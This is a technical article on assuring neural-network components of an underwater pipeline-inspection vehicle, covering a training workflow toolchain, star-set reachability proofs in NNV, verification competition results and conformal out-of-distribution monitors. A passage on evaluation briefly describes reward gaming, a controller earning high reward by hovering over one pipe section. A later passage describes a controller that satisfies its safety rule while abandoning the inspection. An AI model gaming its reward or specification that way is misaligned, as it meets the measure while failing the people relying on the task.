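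A status table shows whether each activity is pending, finished or in error. When a job fails, the executor stops the workflow and reports the error. After someone fixes the cause, the workflow resumes at the failed job, so a crash during evaluation does not require repeating the training.

### Two networks and a 15-minute workflow

The 2020 paper applies the language to the sonar-guided version of the pipeline vehicle. Its perception network labels the pixels of each sonar image and follows the design of SegNet, a convolutional network that compresses an image into a small set of features and then expands them back to full size. The control network has only two layers and turns these labels and the vehicle's state into commands. The perception network trains on labelled images, while the control network trains by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require people to specify the right command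 for every moment.

The simplest of the paper's three workflows trains the control network and then evaluates it. During training, the vehicle runs a set number of randomly generated missions, called episodes, and the software adjusts the network's weights as rewards arrive. A data edge then passes the trained network to an evaluation job, where the weights stay fixed.

The evaluation scores the whole vehicle's performance instead of reusing the training reward. The reward only approximates what the engineers want, so a network can earn a high reward while behaving badly. For example, if the reward counted only the time the pipe stayed in view, a vehicle could earn a high reward by hovering over one section and never inspecting the rest.

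An experienced user built this workflow in about 15 minutes, but running it may take hours or days. The paper gives no score for the trained controller, and the status display in the paper shows that training had finished but evaluation was still pending. The example is therefore evidence of how much of an engineer's time the workflow takes, but not of how well the vehicle avoids obstacles.

### Searching twelve training settings

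A second workflow looks for good hyperparameters (settings the engineer chooses before training) for the perception network. Hartsell and colleagues varied the optimizer, which is the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments, and the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data. They tried stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSprop, each with 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs. An iteration block worked through all 12 combinations and recorded the mean squared error of each trained network.

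| Epochs | SGD | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.057 | 0.057 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.032 | 2.485 |
| 6 | 0.951 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.904 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

SGD's loss was still 0.904 after eight epochs, about 80 times Adam's. RMSprop reached the lowest loss in the table, 0.010, but its loss was far higher at four epochs than at two. The researchers suggest that the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, may have been too large, but they did not test this. A search that picks the lowest loss would choose RMSprop over Adam, at 0.011, but the difference is tiny and each result comes from a single training run. Adam's loss fell steadily with more epochs, so it looks like the safer choice until someone repeats the runs with different random seeds.

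The grid also involves more training than necessary. Its 12 runs total 3 × (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) = 60 epochs. Training each optimizer once for eight epochs, and saving the loss after every second epoch, would fill the same table in 24 epochs.

The loss has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. The winning network's score is slightly too good, because the search used the same test data to choose it. The loss is also an average over the whole image. If the pipe fills 2 percent of a sonar image and the rest is seafloor, a network that labels everything as seafloor gets 98 percent of the pixels right but is useless for following the pipe.

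An engineer built the workflow in less than an hour. Doing the same search by hand would have required checking for the end of each of the 12 training runs, changing the settings and starting the next one.

### Feeding failed missions back into the training data

The largest workflow covers every step of building the perception network. It collects labelled data in simulation, runs the 12-way search, trains an assurance monitor on the same data, and evaluates the network and monitor inside the complete vehicle over a campaign of scenarios. A Python script then picks out the scenarios in which the vehicle performed unsatisfactorily and adds them to the data collection job for the next pass. Each pass repeats the full search, so four passes would mean 48 training runs of the perception network. This workflow also took less than an hour to build, and running it took several hours of computing.

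The loop concentrates simulation time on conditions where the vehicle performs badly. For example, the vehicle might fail whenever a rock lies just beyond a left bend. Random simulations might produce that layout once in a hundred runs, but the loop adds it to the training data as soon as it causes a failure. With a fixed training set, an engineer would have to notice the pattern and build the cases by hand.

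However, a failed scenario stops being an independent test once it joins the training data. Suppose 5 of 50 scenarios fail, the workflow adds those 5 to the training set, and the vehicle passes all 50 after retraining. This shows that the network can learn those five cases, but not that the failure rate on new missions has dropped from 10 percent to zero. To estimate that rate, the engineer needs new scenarios that are never used for training. Even if the vehicle passed 50 of these without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

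The loop can also only find failures that the evaluation campaign can produce. If no scenario contains a sloping seabed, the loop will not add any failures on slopes to the training data.

Another limit is that the evaluation scores the complete vehicle, but this workflow retrains only the perception network. More labelled sonar images should help if the vehicle hit a rock that perception labelled as seafloor, but they won't if perception found the rock and the control network turned too late. In that case the same scenario may fail on every pass, so the script needs a rule for when to stop retraining, and an engineer has to work out which network was at fault. Hartsell and colleagues do not report how many passes their loop made or whether failures decreased, so the benefit of retraining is plausible but unmeasured in this example.

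### The limits of the 2020 version and later changes

The 2020 executor ran the passes of a loop one after another, even when they did not depend on each other. The 12 training runs of the search were independent. If every epoch takes equally long, running them in parallel on 12 machines would take 8 epochs, the length of the longest run, instead of 60. The passes of the outer loop can't run in parallel because each needs the failures from the one before. The undated slides for Hartsell and colleagues' talk on the paper list parallel execution as a recent improvement, and Karsai's 2022 slides show parallel "for" loops alongside sequential "while" loops.

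Workflows could not contain other workflows. The team had to rebuild the hyperparameter search inside the larger workflow, so a correction to one copy would not reach the other. The talk slides, however, list nested workflows as supported, along with the team's replacement of Gradle with its own executor in Python.

In 2020 a workflow could loop but could not yet branch, for example to send a good network to evaluation and a poor one back for more data. The talk slides still list full support for branches as future work. The 2022 slides include a branch that depends on a user-specified condition, along with filter and join operations, which select or combine the results of several jobs.

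Debugging is the one limitation that the later slides do not clearly resolve. In 2020 an engineer could step through a single activity in an interactive notebook but had no straightforward way to step through the Python scripts that control the loops. The talk slides still list better debugging as planned, and the single-stepping in the 2022 slides applies to evaluation runs. This is a weakness in the retraining loop, where a faulty script could drop failed scenarios and the workflow would still finish without an error.

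### Provenance practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent tools record much the same information as the toolchain did. W3C PROV is a web standard for describing where data came from, and RO-Crate is a format for packaging research data with its description. According to *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, both record how data, activities, software and environments derive from one another. The toolchain kept its lineage records in its own metadata files. A shared format makes it easier for an outside reviewer to read such records with other software.

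The 2020 version lacked workflow features that engineers now expect, and later releases added some of them. *Model management to support systems engineering workflows using ontology-based knowledge graphs* (2025) uses a workflow language that allows nested workflows and steps with different outcomes, such as a valid or an invalid model. Each execution records when activities started and ended. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025), a US supercomputing centre, describes workflow tools that run many tasks at once and automate error handling and restarts. The 2020 executor could stop at an error and resume, but a person had to correct the error first.

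The larger difference is that *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* turns the lineage into explicit judgements, such as whether two pieces of evidence share a common cause of error and whether a result still applies to the current configuration. For the pipeline vehicle, the test loss and the heading error both depend on the same simulator and planner, so a fault in either could distort both numbers. The toolchain records the facts needed to see this but leaves the judgement to the engineer. *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components* (Karsai, 2024) addresses the related problem of keeping safety arguments current as the underlying software changes.

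## Proving that a learned controller avoids an obstacle

Simulated missions reveal only the failures that occur in them, while a proof can cover every starting state in a region. In a 2020 case study, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attempted such a proof for an underwater vehicle that has to steer around a box near its path. A small neural network sets the vehicle's heading and speed from two sonar measurements. The proof does not cover the camera-based pipeline follower, which is a different network.

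The method computes the vehicle's reachable set at each second of a run and checks that all of it stays more than two metres from the obstacle's centre. The hard part is computing these sets for a neural network without losing too much precision.

### Star sets and linear layers

Researchers had already used star sets to verify large linear systems when Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied them to neural networks. A star set has a centre *c*, basis vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ:

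Θ = { *c* + α₁*v*₁ + … + αₘ*v*ₘ : *P*α ≤ *q* }.

Each point in the set is the centre plus some amount of each basis vector. The matrix *P* and the vector *q* encode the constraints on those amounts.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, the first between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. The possible inputs form a square with its centre at (2, 1). Each point in the square is the centre plus α₁ times the basis vector (1, 0) plus α₂ times the basis vector (0, 1), where both coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1 gives the corner (3, 0).

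A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W* and adds a vector *b*. Applied to a star set, this gives

*W*(*c* + Σ αᵢ*v*ᵢ) + *b* = (*Wc* + *b*) + Σ αᵢ(*Wv*ᵢ).

The result is another star set, with a new centre and new basis vectors but the same constraints. For example, suppose the layer outputs *x*₁ − 2 and *x*₁ + *x*₂. The centre moves to (0, 3), the vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), and (0, 1) stays the same. The square becomes a parallelogram with corners at (−1, 1), (−1, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 5).

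That took three small matrix multiplications. The more familiar description of such a shape is a list of inequalities on the outputs themselves, but applying a linear layer to that list takes more computation, as the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains.

### How a ReLU splits a set

After the linear step, most of the networks in the case study apply a ReLU to each neuron, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. In the example, the second output lies between 1 and 5, so its ReLU changes nothing. The first output lies between −1 and 1, so the software has to treat the negative and positive halves of the parallelogram separately.

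The first output equals α₁, which makes the cut simple:

- Where α₁ ≥ 0, the ReLU has no effect. The star set keeps its centre and vectors and gains one constraint, −α₁ ≤ 0. It is now a parallelogram with corners at (0, 2), (0, 4), (1, 3) and (1, 5).
- Where α₁ < 0, the first output becomes zero. The centre stays at (0, 3), both basis vectors become (0, 1), and the set gains the constraint α₁ ≤ 0. All that remains is a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 4).

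The exact output is the union of the two, which looks like a parallelogram with a short spike hanging from its lower left corner.

Each output point keeps the coefficients of the input that produced it. The tip of the spike, (0, 1), comes from α₁ = α₂ = −1, and putting those values into the original star set gives the input (1, 0). If the tip were in an unsafe region, an engineer would know which input led there. Tran and colleagues use this to compute the complete set of inputs that violate a requirement. They add the unsafe region's constraints to each output star and use a linear programming solver to check whether any coefficients satisfy all the constraints. If no output star has such coefficients, the network is safe on that input set.

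The main difficulty is the number of stars. Each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may split every star that reaches it, so a network with *N* neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ stars. The number is usually far smaller, because many neurons have inputs that stay on one side of zero for the whole input set. The software first computes the range of each neuron's input, then skips the neurons that cannot split a star.

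Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested the method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance in *NNV*, the paper on the group's Neural Network Verification tool. For one safety property, their appendix lists counts, apparently of stars, that range from 88 to 70,631 depending on the network. The exact method settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds.

They also tested an approximate version that never splits. Where a neuron's input *x* ranges from *l* < 0 to *u* > 0, it replaces the bent ReLU line with a triangle that encloses it:

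*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

The triangle approximation adds one coefficient and three constraints but leaves only one star. In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so at *x* = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. On the aircraft networks, the approximate version took 52 seconds instead of 1,371 but left 16 of the 45 cases undecided.

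### Feedback and the interval hull

The network's output moves the vehicle, which changes the network's next input. Every star that leaves the controller therefore becomes a starting set for the next step, where it may split again. If each star split into three at every step, a 24-step run would end with 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, stars.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues avoid this by merging all the stars after each step into a single interval hull, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains every star. Their algorithm stores only the smallest and largest value of each quantity.

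In the worked example, the box runs from 0 to 1 in the first output and from 1 to 5 in the second. Its area is 4 and the exact set's is 2, so half of the box is unreachable. The point (1, 1) is in the box, but the first output is 1 only when the first input is 3, and the second output is then at least 3. If (1, 1) were the only unsafe point, the network could be proved safe with the exact set but not with the box.

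Like any over-approximation, the box can cause false alarms but can't hide a collision in the model. Its error can build up over time. If a system's state rotates by 45 degrees at each step, the true set never grows, but each new box must be 1.41 times as wide as the last to enclose it after the rotation. After ten steps the computed set is 32 times too wide.

Boxing also discards the links between quantities. If the vehicle is either fast and turning left or slow and turning right, the box also contains a fast vehicle turning right. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes a related weakness in another method, which keeps the link between vehicle and controller within a step but loses it from one step to the next.

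### A simpler vehicle for the proof

The controller has two inputs, the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle would pass on its current course. It has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and four outputs, two for the change of heading and two for the speed.

The team trained the controller with vanilla policy gradient, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. When the path ahead was clear, the reward penalised any change of heading. When an obstacle was in the way, the penalty depended on the closest point of approach, and the reward encouraged turning.

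The controller had only 64 neurons and was easy to analyse, but the rest of the simulated vehicle was not. A highly nonlinear function converts the network's four outputs into a desired heading change and speed. A PID controller turns those into actuator commands, and the simulator computes how the vehicle moves through the water. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues judged reachability analysis of this whole chain intractable, so they built a second version of the vehicle for the proof.

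| Part of the simulated vehicle | Replacement in the proof |
|---|---|
| Sonar processing that gives distance and closest approach | A network with 7 hidden layers of 10 neurons |
| Controller network | None, the same network |
| Function that converts four outputs to two commands | A network with 3 hidden layers and 50 neurons in total |
| PID controller and vehicle physics | A linear model with 8 states |

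The linear model has the form

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*),

where *u* holds the two commands and *x* holds eight numbers that describe the vehicle's condition. The team steered the simulated vehicle through varied manoeuvres, recorded the results and fitted the matrices to the data. This is called system identification. The eight numbers have no direct physical meaning, but a further matrix *C* converts them into three outputs that include the horizontal position. The model leaves out depth, which the simulated vehicle holds constant.

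The three networks have 184 neurons between them, so the worst case at each step is 2¹⁸⁴ stars. Only one of the three would run on the vehicle. The other two replace nonlinear functions, which are harder to handle with star sets than ReLU networks are. These replacements add two more approximations, and the paper gives no error figure for either.

### The algorithm, one second at a time

Each pass through the algorithm covers one second. In the second of the four test scenarios, the vehicle starts about 49 metres from the obstacle and points almost directly at it.

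1. The software multiplies the current set of states by *C* to get the possible positions. At the start, this is a tiny patch around one point.
2. It passes that set through the sonar network, which returns a set of distances and closest approaches. If the network is accurate, the distances are near 49 metres and the closest approaches near zero.
3. The controller network turns these into a set of four-number outputs.
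4. The third network turns those into a set of heading changes and speeds. This set may consist of several stars, because the software computes all three networks exactly.
5. For each of these stars, the software uses *A* and *B* to compute where the vehicle could be one second later, typically about 1.5 metres further on.
6. It replaces all the resulting stars with their interval hull.
7. If the new box overlaps the unsafe region, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it returns to the first step with the new box, until the vehicle has passed the obstacle.

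The calculation loses precision mainly when it takes the interval hull, which is a box. The paper's prose describes this step as taking a convex hull, which is tighter. In the worked example, the convex hull has an area of 2.5, compared with 4 for the box. But the printed algorithm uses the box, so the published sets are probably looser than the prose implies.

### Four scenarios

The obstacle in each scenario is a box with one-metre edges. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took a starting point from a simulated trajectory, estimated the model's eight state values there and allowed each to vary by up to 0.0001 in either direction. The starting distances and straight-course distances in the table are calculated from the positions and headings they report.

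| Scenario | Starting distance | Closest distance on a straight course | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 m | 8.2 m | 24 s | Safe |
| 2 | 48.9 m | 0.4 m | 30 s | Safe |
| 3 | 16.9 m | 3.6 m | 11 s | Inconclusive |
| 4 | 30.9 m | 3.7 m | 29 s | Safe |

Scenario 2 is the hardest of the successful tests, because without a turn the vehicle would hit the middle of the obstacle. The computed sets show that, from every state in the starting box, the model turns away in time.

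In the other three scenarios, a vehicle that held its heading would stay more than two metres from the obstacle's centre. The proofs for scenarios 1 and 4 therefore show that the controller does not steer a safe vehicle into danger. This is useful to know about a learned controller, but it is a weaker result than showing that the controller can escape a collision.

In scenario 4 the model never came within 12 metres of the obstacle's centre, although a straight course would have passed 3.7 metres from it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that a small early turn let the controller keep its distance without changing course again, and they note that such behaviour could be undesirable. On an inspection mission, a vehicle that stays 12 metres from every rock may lose sight of the pipe. The safety rule does not require the vehicle to stay near the pipe, so a controller could satisfy it while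 abandoning the inspection.

Scenario 3 ended when the computed set touched the unsafe region at the eleventh step. The paper labels the scenario unsafe but calls the result inconclusive, which is correct because an over-approximation can include states the vehicle never reaches. At about 1.5 metres a second, a vehicle on a straight course would draw level with the obstacle at roughly the eleventh second, 3.6 metres to one side of its centre. Either the controller steered the model closer than that, or the computed set had grown too wide.

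A sign error may explain the overlap in scenario 3. The paper's appendix lists the range of each state at the start of each scenario, and nearly all of the ranges are 0.0002 wide. The first range in scenario 3 runs from −0.0443 to +0.0441, which is 442 times as wide. With a minus sign on the second number, the width would be exactly 0.0002 and the first state would be close to −0.04, as it is in the other three scenarios. An error only in the printed appendix would not affect the result, but if it was also in the code, the analysis began with a far larger set than intended, which alone could explain the overlap. The team published its code, so rerunning scenario 3 with the corrected range would show which it was.

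According to the tool paper by Tran and colleagues, when NNV's approximate analysis finds a possible violation, NNV runs 1,000 random simulations from the starting set. If any simulation breaks the rule, the system is proven unsafe; otherwise the result stays unknown.

### The system that the theorem covers

The result for scenario 2 applies to the linear model and the three networks connected to it. If the model starts with all eight state values inside the printed ranges, its position is more than two metres from the obstacle's centre at every whole second until it has passed the obstacle. The result does not cover the simulated vehicle or any real vehicle, which are different systems.

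The team tested the linear model on a recorded trajectory they had not used to fit it. Given the same commands, the model's position differed from the simulated vehicle's by about 0.6 metres on average. They considered this small for a vehicle that is two metres long and travels at 1.5 metres a second, but comparing the error with the safety margin is more useful.

If the vehicle's position means the middle of its hull, the nose is one metre ahead of it. A corner of the one-metre box is 0.71 metres from the box's centre. With the nose pointing straight at a corner, the two-metre rule leaves

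2 − 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 metres

of clear water, which is half the average model error. A vehicle that moves forward will normally be side-on to the obstacle at its closest point, which is kinder. The nearest corner is then about 1.3 metres from the hull's centre line. An average error of 0.6 metres still uses up nearly half of that, and the largest error on a run is bigger than the average.

The proof also checks the position only once a second. If a vehicle on a straight course is exactly two metres from the centre at two consecutive checks, it comes within 1.85 metres of the centre halfway between them, which reduces the clearance by another 0.15 metres.

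This matters most in scenario 2, where safety depends on the turn and the paper's text gives no closest distance. In scenario 4 there were 10 metres to spare, so an error of a metre or so would be harmless. Scenario 1 probably had a comfortable margin too, since the vehicle needed little or no correction to a course that passed 8.2 metres from the obstacle.

According to the figure captions, the vehicle's actual trajectory stayed inside the computed sets in all four scenarios. If those trajectories come from the full simulator, they are evidence that the linear model was good enough in those scenarios. But each is a single run from one starting point, and the proof was meant to cover more than individual runs.

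There is a standard way to include the error in the calculation. The model becomes

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*),

where *w* can take any value up to a stated limit at every step. The reachable sets then grow to cover every vehicle whose behaviour stays within that limit of the model's. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not do this. Enlarging the two-metre circle afterwards would be simpler but less reliable, because a vehicle that drifts from its predicted position also gets different sonar readings, and the network then issues different commands. The validation run could not show this effect, since the model and the simulated vehicle received identical commands.

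The same group found that a small change in the model can overturn a safety result. In the tool paper, Tran and colleagues analyse a neural network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front, which brakes suddenly. With a linear model of the cars, they proved the controller safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 metres a second. They then added a friction term that changes a car's acceleration by about 0.045 metres per second squared at 30 metres a second, less than one percent of the braking command. With friction included, they found the controller unsafe in all six speed ranges, including the three that had been safe before. Tran and colleagues call this surprising and warn that controllers trained in simulation may not work on real systems, because the simulator never matches the real system exactly. The warning also applies to the underwater controller, which was trained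 in one model and verified in another.

The analysis also covers only a very small starting region, since ranges of ±0.0001 contain only nearly identical states. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that the four scenarios extend to any case with the same distance and closest approach, because the controller has no other inputs. This holds for the controller's first command, but the vehicle's later motion depends on all eight states, so a vehicle that is already turning will follow a different path from one that is not. To cover the approach to an obstacle properly, an engineer would have to divide a realistic range of starting states into many small boxes and repeat the analysis for each.

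These proofs can still be evidence in an assurance case if the claim they support is about the model. A claim about the simulated vehicle also needs a bound on the model error.

### How NNV developed

The case study used NNV, a toolbox for the engineering software MATLAB. Its first version handled ordinary and convolutional networks as well as control loops. For images, the team generalised the star set to the ImageStar, whose centre and basis vectors are themselves images. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) gives an exact method and an approximate one that uses the same triangle as before.

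Karsai reports an analysis of VGG-16, the image classifier in the project's verification goals, that took 574 seconds on one processor core. It showed that the network would keep its classification of an image when an attacker added a chosen noise pattern multiplied by up to 2 × 10⁻⁸. This meets the target for size and speed, but the disturbance is tiny, and murky water changes an image far more. The proof also covers only the classifier, not a vehicle that uses it. A proof for the camera-based pipeline follower would need both a large set of images and a model of how the vehicle's motion changes the next image.

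Version 2 added support for several network types, including semantic segmentation networks, the type that the team's later pipeline vehicle uses to label sonar pixels. *NNV3* (Johnson, 2026) presents the third version, which has new star sets for video, graph data and networks whose weights may vary slightly.

NNV3 also has a mode for problems too large for a proof. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that bounds the outputs using sampled examples. According to the tool's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), this mode scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

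The trade-off between precision and speed remains. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, notes that the exact star method is often infeasible for very large networks. NNV therefore also offers the triangle approximation and a relaxed version of it that lets users choose how much extra looseness to accept for speed.

### Control loops in 2025 and 2026

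Most of this later work concerns networks in isolation. For networks inside a feedback loop, the best record of progress is a yearly competition in which developers run their tools on the same problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools and 12 benchmarks, or 23 problems counting variants. NNV settled 15 of them, proving safety or success in nine and showing that the controller fails in six. The other eight results were unknown because its sets were too loose. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, settled 21, although for one of them it had to shrink the starting region to 40 percent of its width in each direction.

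In one benchmark that resembles the underwater problem, a simplified robot has to avoid a square obstacle for six seconds and then reach a goal. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of possible states instead of single points, so that small uncertainties would change its behaviour less. NNV verified the controller trained on sets in 405 seconds, after dividing the starting region into pieces, but could not verify the ordinary one. CORA verified both, taking 2 seconds for the controller trained on sets and 423 seconds for the ordinary one.

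A controller's training thus affects how easily anyone can prove it safe. The underwater controller was trained with ordinary policy gradient. Training it on sets of states might have allowed proofs for larger starting regions than ±0.0001, though nobody has reported trying this on the vehicle.

Competition results also show that whether a controller is proved safe can depend on how the system is modeled. Most of the tools assume that the controller updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it in between, while immrax assumes continuous updates. On a pendulum benchmark, CORA and NNV proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a case in which it fails. Both results are correct for the version of the system that each tool analyzed.

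Four tools took part in the 2026 competition, and NNV was not among them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, reused the 12 benchmarks and found that essentially the same problems were solved. The clearest improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach, one of the tools, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety rule.

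No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest physical models have 12 states. The eight-state underwater model was therefore a fairly typical size for this kind of proof, and still is in 2026. It has far fewer than the 100 dimensions that DARPA gave as an illustrative target for the final phase.

### Checking reachable sets during a mission

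Reachability can also work as a run-time check, which avoids the need to analyse the network. Karsai describes a method from Johnson's group in which the software takes the network's latest command, assumes that it stays fixed for a short time, and computes where the vehicle could go. If the resulting set touches an obstacle, a simpler safety controller takes over. This combination of a complex controller and a trusted fallback is called a Simplex architecture.

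The calculation has to finish before the vehicle has to act on it. The method represents the reachable states as boxes, which are quick to compute. It is an anytime algorithm, so it can stop at a deadline and still return a valid, if looser, result. The code is written in C and allocates no memory while running, so engineers can bound its worst-case running time on a small onboard computer.

The method doesn't use the network's internals, so the size of the network doesn't matter. The team demonstrated it on a one-tenth-scale race car with a network that chose steering directions from camera images. It would also suit the pipeline vehicle's camera network, which closed-loop proofs are far from able to handle.

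The look-ahead check still needs equations for the vehicle's motion, so model error remains a problem, though over a few seconds instead of 30. The look-ahead also has to be long enough for the fallback to work. At 1.5 metres a second, a two-second look-ahead covers three metres, so a vehicle that needs four metres to turn away would get its warning too late. The software also needs the positions of the obstacles. If the sonar misses a rock, the check will pass a course that leads straight into it.

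## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A sonar network may miss a rock in conditions unlike its training data, and the project's assurance monitors are meant to detect such conditions. Xenofon Koutsoukos's group at Vanderbilt built most of them on inductive conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms under certain assumptions.

### From a score to a p-value

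The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that grows as an input becomes less like the training data. One simple score is the average distance from a new image to its most similar training images. The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineer splits the available data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. The software trains the network, and anything the score needs, on the proper training set.
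3. It scores every calibration example and stores the sorted scores.
4. During a mission, it scores each new input and computes the share of calibration examples that score at least as high. This share is the p-value.

With calibration scores α₁ to αₙ and a new score α,

*p* = |{ *i* : αᵢ ≥ α }| / *n*.

If the calibration set has 200 sonar images and only two of them score at least as high as a new image, the p-value is 2/200, or 0.01. This would trigger an alarm if the threshold were set at 0.05.

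If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. Its p-value is then below 0.05 about 5 percent of the time, so the threshold limits the false-alarm rate whatever the images look like. The formula above gives a p-value of zero when an image is stranger than every calibration example. The textbook version adds one to both the count and *n*, which gives 1/201 in that case and makes the limit exact.

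The cap on false alarms holds for any score, even a useless one. A score drawn at random would set off alarms for 5 percent of normal inputs and 5 percent of strange ones. Only tests can establish how many strange inputs a monitor catches. Karsai lists three possible explanations for an alarm: a rare case from the training conditions, an input truly unlike the training data, or training examples that were not independent draws from one distribution.

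### Credibility and confidence

When a network chooses among labels, the score can depend on the label too, for instance through the distance to training examples with that label. Each possible label then has its own p-value. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, which applies the idea to the network that diagnoses thruster faults, defines two quantities for the chosen label:

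credibility = the p-value of the chosen label

confidence = 1 − the largest p-value among the other labels

The table gives invented p-values for a patch of a sonar image that a network has labelled as pipe.

| Pipe | Seafloor | Obstacle | Credibility | Confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.98 | Pipe fits, and nothing else does |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Pipe and seafloor both fit |
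| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.995 | No label fits |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 | Seafloor fits better |

The third row has the highest confidence but the least trustworthy label. Its confidence of 0.995 means that the other labels fit even worse than pipe, not that the patch has a 99.5 percent chance of showing a pipe.

### Adding up evidence from many frames

At ten frames a second, a one-hour mission produces 36,000 frames. A p-value threshold of 0.01 on single frames would cause about 360 false alarms in a normal mission. A threshold of 0.0001 would cut that to three or four, but a p-value that small requires about 10,000 calibration examples. The lower threshold would also miss slow changes, such as thickening silt, that make many frames slightly unusual without making any single frame extreme.

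The monitors therefore combine p-values. The power martingale multiplies one factor per p-value:

*M* = ε*p*₁^(ε−1) × ε*p*₂^(ε−1) × … × ε*p*ₙ^(ε−1),

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the alarm threshold. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Three frames at 0.01 give 125, while three at 0.5 give 0.35.

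If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, each factor in the product *M* averages exactly 1, and the chance that *M* ever reaches 100 is at most one in a hundred. The best ε depends on how small the p-values are, which nobody knows in advance. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) avoids choosing ε by averaging *M* over all values of ε between 0 and 1.

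A product that runs for a whole mission becomes slow to react. With ε = 0.5, each ordinary frame typically shrinks *M* by about 18 percent, so after 100 of them *M* is around four billionths. It would then take 12 frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 to bring *M* back to 1. Limiting the product to a short stretch of recent evidence prevents this.

### Scores from trained networks

Searching for the nearest training images is too slow for a vehicle. In an experiment with an automatic braking system, the camera delivered a new frame every 50 milliseconds, and the search had to compare each frame with 8,160 stored images, which take up about 1.2 GB even at one byte per value. The search took about 2.1 seconds per frame on a desktop computer with a graphics card (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*).

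Either of two trained networks replaces the search and needs only its own weights and the list of calibration scores at run time.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Because it trains on the LEC's own training images, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The squared difference between the original and the copy is the score. The encoding step returns a range of possible codes, so the software can draw several codes per frame, rebuild the image from each, and obtain several p-values. It combines these into *M* and keeps a running total,

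*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *M*ₜ − δ),

and raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. The constant δ drains the total, so the effect of one odd frame fades. In the experiments the total used the logarithm of *M*, which otherwise grows too large.

Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network to map every training image to a point near a fixed centre. A new image's score is the squared distance from its point to that centre. The network could meet this goal trivially by mapping every image to the same point, so the design leaves out the constant terms and bounded activation functions that would make this possible. SVDD gives only one p-value per frame, and the software multiplies the factors from a sliding window of recent frames, usually 10 to 20.

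| Computation in the braking experiment | Median time per frame |
|---|---|
| The braking network that the monitor watches | 3.9 ms |
| Search for the 10 nearest training images | 2,098 ms |
| VAE with 5 rebuilt images | 15.5 ms |
| VAE with 10 rebuilt images | 31.4 ms |
| VAE with 20 rebuilt images | 64.7 ms |
| SVDD | 2.3–2.4 ms |

Cai and Koutsoukos describe the detectors' run times as similar to those of the monitored networks, which is fair for SVDD but not for the VAE. With ten images, the VAE takes eight times as long as the braking network, and with 20 it misses the 50-millisecond deadline. The BlueROV2 would carry a Raspberry Pi or an NVIDIA Jetson, both much slower than the desktop used in the test. SVDD looks like the more practical choice for the vehicle, unless the sonar delivers images slowly enough to leave time for a VAE.

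### Monitoring the pipeline vehicle

The toolchain builds a monitor as part of the training step. According to Vanderbilt University, the choice of monitor depends on the LEC's architecture and how it was trained. The provenance records cover the training data of both the LEC and its monitor. An engineer who retrains a network on cloudy water can therefore see that its old monitor, trained on clear water, is out of date. The old monitor would keep raising alarms about conditions that the new network can handle.

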